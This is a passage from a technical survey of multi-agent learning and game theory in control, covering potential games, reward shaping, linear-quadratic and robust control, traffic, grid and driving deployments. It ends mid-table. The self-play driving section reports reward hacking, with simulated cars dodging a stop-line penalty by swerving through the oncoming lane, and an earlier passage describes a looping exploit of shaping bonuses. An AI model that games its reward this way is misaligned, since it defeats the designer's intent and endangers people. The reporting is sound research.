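Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved the first bound on how long log-linear learning takes to converge in general potential games. If the best outcome is better than the next best by a clear margin, the bound grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents, which is unavoidable because maximising a general potential is NP-hard.

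The bound is a poor guide to actual running times. For five agents with four actions each, a potential between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound is above 10⁴¹ steps, although a central computer could find the best outcome by checking 1,024 joint actions. The method converged in simulations by Maddux and colleagues, and the margin strongly affected how long it took. They also prove similar bounds for agents that compare only two actions at a time and for agents with noisy rewards.

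Large groups can get close to the best outcome much faster if many agents are interchangeable. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) divides the agents into populations whose members have the same options, and lets rewards depend only on how many members of each population choose each action. In its version of the rule, agents using an uncommon action update more often. The time needed is then roughly proportional to the number of agents, even if agents slowly join and leave, but it still grows exponentially with the numbers of populations and actions.

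### Adding a state

Marden and Wierman show that adding a state can overcome the limits of budget-balanced rules. For example, each site can record the order in which its robots arrived and pay its full value to the first. The rewards then always sum to W. In the three-site game, the best allocation is now an equilibrium, because if robot 1 moved from the north to the middle, it would arrive second and earn nothing. Priority depends on the order of arrival, so the designer doesn't have to guess which robot should have it. The allocation worth 11 is still an equilibrium, so this state improves the best equilibrium but not the worst.

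Marden introduced *state-based potential games* in 2012 as a general framework for such designs. They are Markov games in which each agent considers only its immediate reward. A function φ(a, x) of the joint action a and state x must meet two conditions:

1. In each state x, the immediate rewards form a potential game with potential φ(·, x).
2. If the agents repeat a joint action a, the state can only move to states x′ with φ(a, x′) ≥ φ(a, x).

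Suppose a and x together maximise φ. By condition 2, φ stays at its maximum while the agents repeat a. By condition 1, no agent can then raise its immediate reward in any state that follows. The agents have therefore reached an equilibrium, although the state may keep changing.

These conditions don't make the game a Markov potential game, but that doesn't matter if the agents are short-sighted. Short-sightedness is acceptable for machines whose designer chooses their objectives, but a company that plans ahead could gain by deviating from an equilibrium for short-sighted agents.

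Li, Xing and colleagues (2020) note in *A strategic learning algorithm for state-based games* that short-sighted agents also don't need to know the transition probabilities. In state-based potential games, agents can reach an equilibrium by remembering one previous step and sometimes switching to an action with a higher reward. For other state-based games, they give a rule that needs two steps of memory and extra conditions on the transitions. If agents ignore one another's reward functions, no learning rule is fast in every state-based game.

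A state can also carry information between agents that can't communicate directly. In Li and Marden (2013), *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, each agent controls a number, and the group wants to minimise a convex cost that depends on all the numbers. Each agent can communicate only with its neighbours, so it stores estimates of the others' numbers as part of the state. Neighbours change these estimates by passing amounts to one another.

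Suppose three agents stand in a line, and their numbers and estimates all start at 0. If agent 1 raises its number to 2, it records 3 × 2 = 6 as its own estimate of that number. It then passes 4 to agent 2, which passes 2 on to agent 3, so all three hold the correct estimate of 2. Whatever the agents pass on, their estimates of a number average to its true value. Each agent's cost combines the group's cost, calculated from estimates, with a penalty for disagreeing with its neighbours. Li and Marden prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the solutions of the group's problem, so the price of anarchy is 1. They also prove that gradient learning reaches these equilibria. This works because the problem is convex, unlike the problem of choosing sites, where a robot can't be partly at A and partly at B.

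### Rewards for agents that plan ahead

If agents plan ahead, rewarding them for their marginal contribution at each step can lead them to act against the group's interest. Suppose a robot can clear a path, for a reward of −1, which lets its partner earn 5 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, this is worth −1 + 4.5 = 3.5 to the group. But the robot's marginal contribution is −1 at the first step and 0 at the second, because by then the path is clear and the partner earns 5 whatever the robot does. The robot will therefore leave the path blocked. Giving each robot the full group reward at every step avoids this problem, but each robot's reward then depends on everyone's actions again.

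Designers also add rewards to speed up learning, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal, but these bonuses can change which behaviour is optimal. If a robot gets 1 for going through a door and 0.3 each time it arrives at the door, it can keep stepping back and returning forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 0.27/0.19, or about 1.42, which is more than the reward for going through.

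*Potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced for single agents in 1999, prevents this. The designer chooses a function Ψᵢ of the state for each agent and replaces its reward by

rᵢ + γ Ψᵢ(s′) − Ψᵢ(s),

where s′ is the next state. (This Ψ has nothing to do with the potential of a potential game.) Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs until only −Ψᵢ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. If Ψᵢ is 0.3 at the door and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 0.27 when it arrives and loses 0.3 when it leaves, so stepping back and forth no longer pays.

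Each agent's value from a state s falls by Ψᵢ(s) whatever policies the agents use. The gain from any deviation therefore stays the same, so the Nash equilibria are unchanged. This result requires the added reward to have exactly this form, with the same γ that the agents use and a bounded Ψᵢ that depends only on the state. If episodes end, Ψᵢ must also be zero at the end. Otherwise the term γᵀΨᵢ(s_T) is left over, and it can reward an agent for finishing in the wrong state.

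For the same reason, shaping can't repair bad incentives. If equal sharing sends both robots to A, it will still do so after shaping. But shaping can change how quickly agents learn and, in a game with several equilibria, which one they reach.

### Sensors, robot teams and wind turbines

Marginal-contribution rewards suit sensor networks because sensors interact only where their ranges overlap. Suppose detecting an event in some area is worth 10, each of two sensors independently detects it with probability 0.8, and running a sensor costs 2. One sensor gives the group 8 − 2 = 6. A second raises the chance of detection to 0.96, which adds 1.6 in value but costs another 2, so the group's total drops to 5.6. Under marginal-contribution rewards, the second sensor earns 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, so it switches off. If the sensors instead split the value of detection equally, each earns 4.8 − 2 = 2.8, so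 both stay on.

Gopalakrishnan describes an earlier design by Campos-Nañez, Garcia and Li for sensors that are either on or off. They proved that every equilibrium covers the whole area, but gave no bound on the price of anarchy. Gopalakrishnan extends the design to sensors that also choose their position, range and power, using the same reward as in the example. A sensor can calculate this reward by communicating only with sensors whose ranges overlap its own. He outlines the extension but doesn't test it.

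In the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) apply the linear-programming method to assigning vehicles to targets and to storing data in wireless networks. *CARE* (2019) uses potential games to let a team of robots cover an unknown area when some fail. Each game involves only robots in the same neighbourhood, which limits the number of joint actions and so makes slow convergence less of a problem. *End-to-End Quality-of-Service Assurance with Autonomous Systems* (2022) shows that the optimal settings in its 5G and 6G control problem correspond to equilibria of a state-based potential game.

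A similar conflict arises between wind turbines, because each one slows the air for those behind it. In the simplest textbook model, a turbine that slows the wind by a fraction a captures 4a(1 − a)² of the wind's power and leaves a wake slower by 2a. A turbine that maximises its own output uses a = 1/3 and captures 59.3%. A second turbine directly behind it then receives wind at a third of the original speed and adds only 2.2%. If the front turbine's reward is its marginal contribution to the pair's output, it uses a = 1/5. The turbines then produce 51.2% and 12.8%, which raises the total from 61.5% to 64.0%, a gain of about 4%.

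In this model, the wake never mixes with the faster air around it, so the model can't predict the gain at a real wind farm. Accurate wake models are also rarely available. Marden, Ruben and Pao therefore proposed in 2013 that turbines learn their settings by trial and error from measured power output.

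## Uses in control engineering

The reward rules in the previous section mostly concern choices among a few options, such as which site to visit. Control engineers more often deal with quantities that vary continuously, such as position, voltage or speed, and a controller is useless to them if it lets such a quantity grow without bound. *Game Theory and Control* (Marden and Shamma, 2018) identifies three areas of control theory where games have played a significant role: teams with different information, distributed control, and zero-sum games against an adversarial environment.

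### Linear-quadratic games

In a linear-quadratic game, the state x is a list of numbers that the agents want to keep near zero, such as a machine's deviations from its intended path. The agents' inputs change the state linearly, and each agent pays a quadratic cost for the deviation and for its own effort:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + Σᵢ Bᵢ uᵢ,ₜ

costᵢ = Σₜ ( xₜᵀ Qᵢ xₜ + uᵢ,ₜᵀ Rᵢ uᵢ,ₜ )

With one agent, this is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering. Its best policy is linear feedback, u = −Kx, where K is the gain. If the other agents use linear feedback, agent i faces a regulator problem too, with A replaced by A₋ᵢ = A − Σ BⱼKⱼ, where the sum runs over the others. Its lowest cost from state x is xᵀPᵢx, and its best response satisfies

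Kᵢ = (Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)⁻¹ BᵢᵀPᵢA₋ᵢ

Pᵢ = Qᵢ + KᵢᵀRᵢKᵢ + (A₋ᵢ − BᵢKᵢ)ᵀ Pᵢ (A₋ᵢ − BᵢKᵢ).

These are called coupled Riccati equations because each agent's equations contain the other agents' gains. Gains that solve all the equations at once and keep the system stable form a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two motors steady a load whose deviation triples at every step if neither acts, so that xₜ₊₁ = 3xₜ + u₁ + u₂. Each motor's loss is x² + uᵢ² per step, without discounting. The equations have three stabilising solutions. One is symmetric, and in the other two one motor applies most of the correction. The table gives the total losses from a starting deviation of 1.

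| | Gains of motors 1 and 2 | Deviation left after one step | Costs of motors 1 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 1.298 and 1.298 | 40% | 3.21 and 3.21 | 6.42 |
| Motor 2 does most of the work | 0.451 and 2.215 | 33% | 1.35 and 6.65 | 8.00 |
| Best joint policy | 1.387 and 1.387 | 23% | 3.08 and 3.08 | 6.16 |

The pair's total cost is 4% higher under the symmetric equilibrium than under the best joint policy, and 30% higher under the other equilibria. As with the robots at the door, the worst outcome occurs when the two motors follow different equilibria. If each relies on the other to make most of the correction, the deviation doubles at every step. If both make most of the correction, they overcorrect, and the deviation changes sign and grows by 43% at every step.

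The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria … Linear Quadratic Games*, give a method for computing all of them when the state is a single number. In their tests with seven agents, the number of equilibria ranged from 1 to 127 and was highest when the agents had similar costs.

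A game with a fixed last step has only one equilibrium in linear feedback, provided that the equations for the gains have a unique solution at every step. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, relate this equilibrium to those of the endless game. Solving the finite game backwards from its last step means repeating a calculation that starts from the agents' final costs. The fixed points of this calculation are exactly the stationary equilibria of the endless game, and the final costs determine which one it reaches, if any.

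With the two motors, equal final costs lead to the symmetric equilibrium. But if motor 2's final cost is 1% higher, each step backwards enlarges the difference by about a fifth, and over a long horizon motor 2 does most of the work. The engineer's choice of final costs therefore selects an equilibrium, even if it was careless. In simulations by Salizzoni and colleagues, the calculation sometimes ended in a repeating cycle of gains, which is also an equilibrium, and sometimes never settled. Mazumdar and co-authors showed that agents that learn by policy gradient may not reach any equilibrium.

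With discounting, an equilibrium can have a low cost even though the system drifts away for ever, a problem that matters more in control than elsewhere. A discounted quadratic cost stays finite as long as the deviation grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step, where γ is the discount factor. The problem can arise even with one agent. For example, if γ = 0.9, the deviation grows by 5% per step without control, and squared deviation has a thousandth of the weight of squared effort, then the optimal policy only slows the growth to 2.3% per step.

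Cavalagli and colleagues give a sufficient condition for ruling this out at the equilibria their method searches for. The ratio of one agent's weight on the squared deviation to its weight on effort has to exceed (1 − γ)²/(4γ²), which is 0.003 for γ = 0.9 and 0.25 for γ = 0.5.

### Robust control as a game against the disturbance

Robust control, also called H-infinity control, treats whatever pushes the system off course as an opponent. Shamma notes that this opponent can stand for outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind, or for errors in the engineer's model. Let w be the disturbance, and suppose xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ. The controller chooses u to minimise, and the disturbance chooses w to maximise,

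Σₜ ( xₜ² + uₜ² − g² wₜ² ).

The number g sets the price that the disturbance pays for its effort. If the game has a finite value, that value is px² for some number p, so it is zero when the system starts at x = 0. The controller's equilibrium policy therefore guarantees, against every possible disturbance, that

Σₜ ( xₜ² + uₜ² ) ≤ g² Σₜ wₜ².

The total squared deviation and effort can never exceed g² times the total squared disturbance. This bound also protects against modelling errors. The system stays stable if the part of the machine that the model omits turns deviation and effort into disturbances whose total square is less than 1/g² times that of the deviation and effort.

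In this example, p solves p = 1 + p/(1 + p − p/g²), and the game has a finite value only if p < g², which holds for every g² above 2. No controller can guarantee a ratio below 2. With a feedback gain k between 0 and 1, the worst disturbance is constant and gives a ratio of (1 + k²)/k².

| Controller | Gain k | Cost from x = 1 with no disturbance | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulator | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
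| Equilibrium for g² = 3 | 0.823 | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| Most robust | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The most robust controller performs 24% worse than the ordinary regulator in calm conditions. However, it tolerates modelling errors whose squared size is up to 50% of the squared size of its signals, compared with 28% for the ordinary regulator.

Policy-gradient methods have much stronger guarantees in linear-quadratic problems than in general-sum games. Fazel and co-authors proved in 2018 that gradient descent finds the best gain for the ordinary linear-quadratic regulator from any stabilising start, although the problem isn't convex. For the zero-sum linear-quadratic game, Kaiqing Zhang, Yang and Başar proved in 2019 that a nested method converges to the equilibrium. In this method, one player computes its full best response before each gradient step by the other.

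If g² = 2 and the controller begins with a gain of 0.3, the worst-case ratio is 12, so the disturbance can raise the cost without limit and has no best response. Kaiqing Zhang, Hu and Başar therefore studied learning starting from a controller that already meets the robustness bound. They proved that natural policy gradient with small enough steps keeps the bound at every update and still reaches the optimum of their design problem. Plain gradient descent has no such guarantee. An engineer can use natural policy gradient to improve a safe linear controller without passing through unsafe ones, but has to find a safe one first.

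Engineers also train neural-network controllers against an opponent, although these proofs don't apply to such controllers. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes tests on a scaled-down road in which a driving policy trained against an adversary outperformed one trained with random noise.

### Networks where agents affect only their neighbours

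A power grid or a road network can have hundreds of controllers, too many for a table of joint states and actions. But each controller directly affects only those next to it. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, use this to shrink the learning problem. In their model, each agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Each agent chooses its action from its own state alone, and all agents try to maximise the group's average reward, so this is a team game.

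Let Qᵢ(s, a) be agent i's expected discounted reward after joint action a in joint state s, under the current policies. Take two situations that differ only at agents more than κ links away from agent i. The **exponential-decay property** says that

| Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′) | ≤ c ρ^(κ+1)

for some constant c and some ρ below 1. It follows from the speed at which influence travels. As *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) sets out, a change moves at most one link per step. A change more than κ links away can't affect agent i's reward for the next κ steps, and by then discounting has multiplied what remains by γ^(κ+1). If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, the property therefore always holds with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ).

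An agent can thus replace Qᵢ with a *truncated* version that depends only on agents within κ links, with an error of at most cρ^(κ+1). The learning algorithm has two parts:

1. While the policies stay fixed, each agent estimates its truncated Qᵢ from the states, actions and rewards in its neighbourhood.
2. Each agent adds up the estimates of all agents within κ links, since its actions affect them too, and takes a gradient step on its own policy.

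For example, a full table for 100 traffic signals along a road, each with two local states and two actions, has 4¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁶⁰. With κ = 2, each signal's table covers only the signals within two positions of it, so it includes at most five signals and 1,024 entries. However, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the error bound is 7.3, which is large given that no value exceeds 10. Lowering the bound to 0.5 requires κ = 28, which makes the table far too large again.

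The approach becomes practical if disturbances also fade as they spread. Qu and colleagues prove that if each agent's local situation approaches its long-run distribution at rate μ per step, the property holds with ρ = γμ. With μ = 0.5 and a constant of 1 in the mixing condition, the bound for κ = 2 falls to about 0.33. This fading is essential without discounting. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) derives a condition under which it occurs, and *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still builds on this property.

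The guarantee covers only an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policies no longer help much. Such a point may be a poor outcome, as in the climbing game. Agents also have to communicate with all other agents within κ links during training, but not afterwards. With κ = 0 they need no communication, and the method reduces to independent learning.

### Traffic signals, voltage and energy markets

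Qu and colleagues include traffic signals among their examples. Each road link is an agent, its state is the number of cars waiting for each turn, its action is which turns get a green light, and its reward falls as the queues grow. They give no results for this model. Earlier, El-Tantawy, Abdulhai and Abdelgawad (2013) simulated 59 intersections in downtown Toronto, where each signal estimated its neighbours' policies and learned a best response to them. Average delay was 39% lower than under the existing signal control, compared with 27% lower when the signals ignored one another. The method is designed to reach an equilibrium between neighbours, but the lower delay doesn't show that the signals reached one.

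In a power grid, solar panels can push the local voltage too high. The inverters that connect them to the grid can correct this by absorbing reactive power, which changes the voltage without using up energy. But many inverters reacting at once can make the voltage swing. The method in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (Shi, Qu et al., 2022) prevents this by restricting what the inverters can learn.

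Write e for the list of voltage errors and uᵢ(eᵢ) for the rate at which inverter i changes its reactive power. In the usual linear model of a local grid, the errors change at the rate Xu, where X is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. The quantity ½eᵀX⁻¹e measures the total error, and it changes at the rate

Σᵢ eᵢ uᵢ(eᵢ).

This sum is negative if every inverter acts to reduce its own error. The voltages then settle whatever else the inverters learn, even during learning. If the inverters act in discrete steps, their responses must also not be too steep. In simulations, the method cut the cost of correcting disturbances by more than 30% and the response time by a third compared with a standard linear rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to stabilise the voltage. The result concerns stability and total cost, and does not involve an equilibrium between inverters with different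 objectives.

In markets for distributed energy, such as home batteries and flexible heating, the participants have different interests, and the engineer can't choose their rewards. The Olympic Peninsula project in Washington State was an early field trial, run in 2006 and 2007 with 112 homes. Thermostats and water heaters responded automatically to prices, and for some homes a local market set a new price every five minutes. Participants saved about 10% on their electricity bills. The devices followed fixed bidding rules, and the market computed prices that balanced supply and demand rather than a Nash equilibrium between strategic households.

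This difference matters when there are few sellers. Suppose n battery owners sell stored energy that costs them nothing, and the price is 1 minus the total sold. The efficient total is 1, but in equilibrium each owner holds some energy back to keep the price up, and the total is n/(n + 1). Two owners together hold back a third of the efficient amount, while 112 hold back less than 1%. Assuming that households take the price as given is therefore reasonable in a large market, but not on a small feeder where two companies control most of the batteries.

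### Two field tests on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a research consortium put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville to try to damp stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic halts and restarts for no visible reason. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team tried both controllers based on mathematical models and learned controllers.

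*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned controller that adjusted the speed and gap settings of each car's cruise control in a large fleet, using target speeds from a central server. The model had only one learning agent, with the other drivers as part of its environment, so the question of an equilibrium didn't arise.

The choice of reward mattered, as in the previous section. When the reward counted only the automated car's fuel, early versions of the controller crashed in simulation or saved fuel for that car without helping the traffic. After the designers included the fuel used by the 24 human-driven cars behind it, the whole group saved fuel. In a simulation of congested traffic in which 4% of the cars used the final controller, fuel economy was 9.1% higher than with human drivers alone.

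The field evidence is weaker because nobody knows what traffic would have been like without the automated cars. Jang and colleagues compared vehicles at different distances behind an automated car. Those within 300 metres varied less in speed and acceleration than those 300 to 600 metres behind, and vehicles close behind used less fuel on average. But they also drove more slowly, and traffic near the automated cars may have differed in other ways. The results are consistent with the automated cars smoothing traffic, but they don't measure how much fuel the experiment saved.

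A multi-agent system has been setting speed limits on the same road since March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System*. They model 67 overhead signs along 17 miles as agents in a Markov game, each choosing a speed limit every 30 seconds. All the signs use one policy, which the designers trained with MAPPO in a simulation with eight signs. Each sign's inputs are the traffic readings from two nearby sensors and the limit just chosen by the next sign down the road. The signs choose in order, starting with the one farthest down the road, so that neighbour's limit is already set.

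Compared with the rule-based system previously used on the road, the learned system cut the delay in responding to unexpected congestion by 75%. It warned drivers correctly of slow traffic ahead 88.6% of the time, a 14% improvement. Preliminary data also show a 26% lower crash rate than before the road had variable limits, but this doesn't show that learning prevents more crashes than rules do. Zhang and colleagues report no equilibrium calculation and evaluate the signs by their effect on traffic.

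### Stability, hard limits and delay

Most convergence theorems concern the policies that agents end up with, but a physical system also has to remain stable while the agents learn. Suppose both motors from the first example start with a gain of zero and repeatedly switch to a best response to the other's last gain. Both jump to 2.70, which overcorrects, and then both drop to 0.15, which is too weak. Eventually both alternate between gains close to 0.451 and 2.215, and the system is unstable at every stage. Yet each motor's choice would stabilise the load if the other kept its gain fixed.

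Control engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a measure of error that always falls, such as the one for the voltages. Li, Zhao and Zhu (2022), in *The role of information structures in game-theoretic multi-agent learning*, point out that Lyapunov methods don't apply directly when agents with different abilities and information learn together, because the combined system is highly nonlinear and may change over time. The best solutions restrict learning in advance, as the voltage controller and the robust version of natural policy gradient do, but both depend on a linear model. For most other systems, engineers train the policy in simulation and freeze it before use, as on Interstate 24.

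Hard limits need separate handling because a penalty in the reward discourages violations without preventing them. On Interstate 24, a sign's speed limit may exceed the next sign's by at most 10 mph, so that drivers slow down gradually. Zhang and colleagues rewarded smooth slowdowns in training and also block any choice that breaks this rule. Further checks adjust limits that differ too much from the actual traffic speed, exceed the legal maximum or jump up for a single sign.

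On signs with the usual 70 mph maximum, these further checks left about 98% of the policy's decisions unchanged. In peak hours, when traffic is heavy, the figure fell to 93% in one direction and 87% in the other. The checks guarantee that the signs stay within the limits, but the designers added them after training, so the policy now operates in a slightly different game from the one it was trained on. A designer could instead include fixed limits in the model from the start. Fink's theorem would still guarantee an equilibrium in a finite game, because it allows restricted policies.

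Even a short measurement delay can invalidate a robustness guarantee. In the robust-control example, the most robust controller removes the whole deviation at each step. If its measurement arrives one step late, the system becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and a deviation of 1 cycles forever through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. The ordinary regulator, which has a lower gain, still brings the deviation to zero. The robustness bound assumes an up-to-date measurement, so the engineer has to include the delay in the model. With one agent, this only means adding recent measurements and actions to the state, but with several agents the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the delay, as in the common-information method.

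To cope with delay in the 100-car experiment, Jang and colleagues used a server to provide target speeds but relied on each car's factory-fitted cruise control, which uses the car's own sensors, to keep a safe distance. The traffic data behind the target speeds were about three minutes old, long enough for a stop-and-go wave to travel roughly a kilometre. During the test week, the server also went offline for about ten minutes one day and responded slowly or not at all the next. Late or missing server messages could make traffic less smooth, but the cars did not depend on them to avoid collisions.

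## Uses in robotics and driving

On Interstate 24, the designers could treat other drivers as part of the environment. This often isn't possible for a robot that works close to people or other machines, because they react to what the robot does. Engineers use Markov games for such robots in two ways. The robot can solve a small game on board several times a second and act on the solution, or a designer can train a policy in simulation against other learning agents and install it in the robot, which then runs without solving a game.

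### Solving a game while moving

The usual alternative to modelling an interaction as a game is to predict what others will do and plan around the prediction. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor and want 1 metre of sideways clearance. Robot 1 steps aside by x metres and robot 2 by y metres, which gives a clearance of x + y. Robot 1 tries to minimise x², plus 4(1 − x − y)² if the clearance is below 1 metre. Robot 2 tries to minimise the same expression with y² in place of x².

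| What each robot assumes about the other | Each steps aside by | Clearance | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will go straight | 0.80 m | 1.60 m | 0.64 |
| It will step aside by 0.80 m | 0.16 m | 0.32 m | 1.88 |
| It will follow the Nash equilibrium | 0.44 m | 0.89 m | 0.25 |

The first two predictions are wrong because the other robot is adjusting too. Both robots' predictions are correct only in equilibrium. However, a robot that plays its equilibrium strategy relies on the other to do the same. If the other robot goes straight instead, the first robot's cost is 1.43, but it would have been 0.80 if the first robot had predicted this.

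Real vehicles move in nonlinear ways and their costs aren't quadratic, so the Riccati equations for linear-quadratic games don't apply directly. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, get round this by solving a series of approximate games. A differential game is the continuous-time counterpart of a Markov game, here without randomness. The algorithm divides time into short steps and works as follows:

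1. Guess a policy for every agent and simulate the path that results over the next few seconds.
2. Near this path, replace the equations of motion with linear ones and each agent's cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game. The solution gives each agent a gain Pᵢ, for reacting to deviations from the path, and a correction αᵢ to its planned input.
4. Give each agent the new policy uᵢ = ûᵢ − Pᵢδx − ηαᵢ, where ûᵢ is its input on the current path, δx is the deviation from that path and η is a small number such as 0.01. A full correction, with η = 1, often leads to a path so different that the approximations no longer hold.
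5. Simulate the new policies and repeat from step 2 until the path stops changing.

In a simulated junction with two cars, a pedestrian and 14 state variables, each round took less than 8 milliseconds on a 2017 laptop, and the whole calculation took less than a quarter of a second. The method was also tested on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people. The robot replanned every 0.25 seconds, starting from its previous solution, and each calculation took less than 50 milliseconds.

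The time per round grows with the cube of the number of agents and the cube of the number of state variables, as *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) also reports. Each agent adds its own state variables, so doubling the number of agents multiplies the time per round by about 64. The method therefore suits a junction with a few road users better than a crowded square.

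The algorithm searches only near its starting guess and is not guaranteed to converge. A single-agent version can shorten each step until the cost falls, but with several agents, a step that lowers one agent's cost may raise another's. If the algorithm does converge, the result is an equilibrium of the last approximate game. It may not even be a local equilibrium of the original game, because the approximation omits some of the ways one agent's inputs affect another's costs.

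The starting guess also affects which solution the robot finds. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people changing places in a narrow hallway, using 500 random starting guesses. All but five results fell into three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom. In the other five, people came within half a metre of each other, although their cost functions penalised any distance below a metre. Six further attempts did not converge, and the team replaced them.

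A robot that finds one equilibrium cannot be sure that the people around it have the same one in mind. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) describes a search that gives the designer some control over which equilibrium the robot finds. In the paper's example, one robot merges across a second robot's lane into a third's. The designer can get anything from an aggressive merge to an over-cautious one by changing how much weight the search gives to the merging robot's cost and to keeping a distance.

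### Working out what others want

The solver needs every agent's cost function, but a robot doesn't know where a pedestrian is going or how much room they want. In the test with two people, the robot's program assumed goals for both. When one person turned sharply right, the robot had to correct its path in later plans. The program also assumed that both people would help avoid a collision. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues warn that this second assumption can make plans less cautious than those of a planner that doesn't use a game.

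Instead of assuming a goal, the robot can consider several possibilities, solve the game for each, and compare the solutions with what it sees. Suppose a driver approaching a junction is equally likely to be patient or hurried. In any half-second, a patient driver would brake with probability 0.8 and a hurried one with probability 0.3. If the driver doesn't brake in two successive half-seconds, the probability of a hurried driver rises to

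0.7² / (0.7² + 0.2²) = 0.92.

This inference depends on which equilibrium the robot is following. In the doorway game, both robots have the same preferences, but in the "robot 1 first" equilibrium, robot 1 goes and robot 2 yields. An observer who expected "robot 2 first" could conclude that robot 1 is impatient when it is only following a different convention, and may not be able to tell the two explanations apart from behaviour alone.

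*AToM* (2025) also models what a person expects of the robot. It assumes that people predict everyone's movements by solving a game of their own, based on their beliefs about how each agent behaves. The robot computes a Nash equilibrium of this imagined game, which predicts both the person's path and the path the person expects the robot to take. It then uses an ordinary planner to respond to the person's predicted path. The system still predicts first and then plans, but uses the game to improve the prediction.

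Few studies directly compare game-based planning with predicting and then planning. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compare calculation times. They note, for example, that an earlier planner for two-car races, which computes the cars' best responses in turn, could replan only twice a second. They do not measure whether their robot moves more safely or efficiently than one that predicts and then plans. *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues, 2025) compares a fast game-based planner with existing methods and reports a trial on an autonomous shuttle bus. To isolate the benefit of modelling the interaction as a game, a test would have to give both planners the same objectives and the same information about other road users.

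### Self-play for driving

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published experiment with self-play for driving. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controls every road user, from pedestrians to trucks. Agents receive rewards for reaching their destinations and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable driving.

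The weights of these rewards vary at random between agents, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. An agent sees the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their goals or reward weights, so it has to cope with other drivers without knowing what kind they are. The designers also had up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

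Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. This cost less than $8,000 at the cloud prices that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues quote. The policy beat the best earlier specialised program on each of three driving benchmarks, although it was trained without human driving data. In one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

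When every simulated driver used the policy with careful settings, the agents averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes, but the figures aren't comparable because the humans drove on real roads among other people. All the Gigaflow results come from simulation. The team used the game to train the policy and did not compute an equilibrium.

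A smaller project shows how much self-play driving depends on scale and on the rewards. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained networks a tenth of the size on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on one benchmark, against Gigaflow's 93. Some of the failures were reward hacking, in which a policy earns its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The simulator penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars avoided the penalty by swerving around the line through the oncoming lane.

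The policy also developed its own rules of priority. The team set up 63 encounters in which a car on a side road, behind a stop line, would have hit a car on the main road if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, which drivers used to the normal rules would not expect. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome only once. Nothing in the rewards favoured the legal order over the reverse, so the cars had settled who goes first for themselves, as the two robots at the door do.

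One solution is to let human data choose the convention. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a small model τ to imitate recorded drivers. They then train a policy π by self-play, using a simple reward for reaching the goal without a crash, and add a penalty

λ E[ KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o) ) ]

to the quantity that training minimises. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the imitator's after observation o. It is large when the policy almost never does something that a human driver often would. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

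Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies among replays of recorded human traffic and compared them with SMART, a leading method based on imitation.

| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
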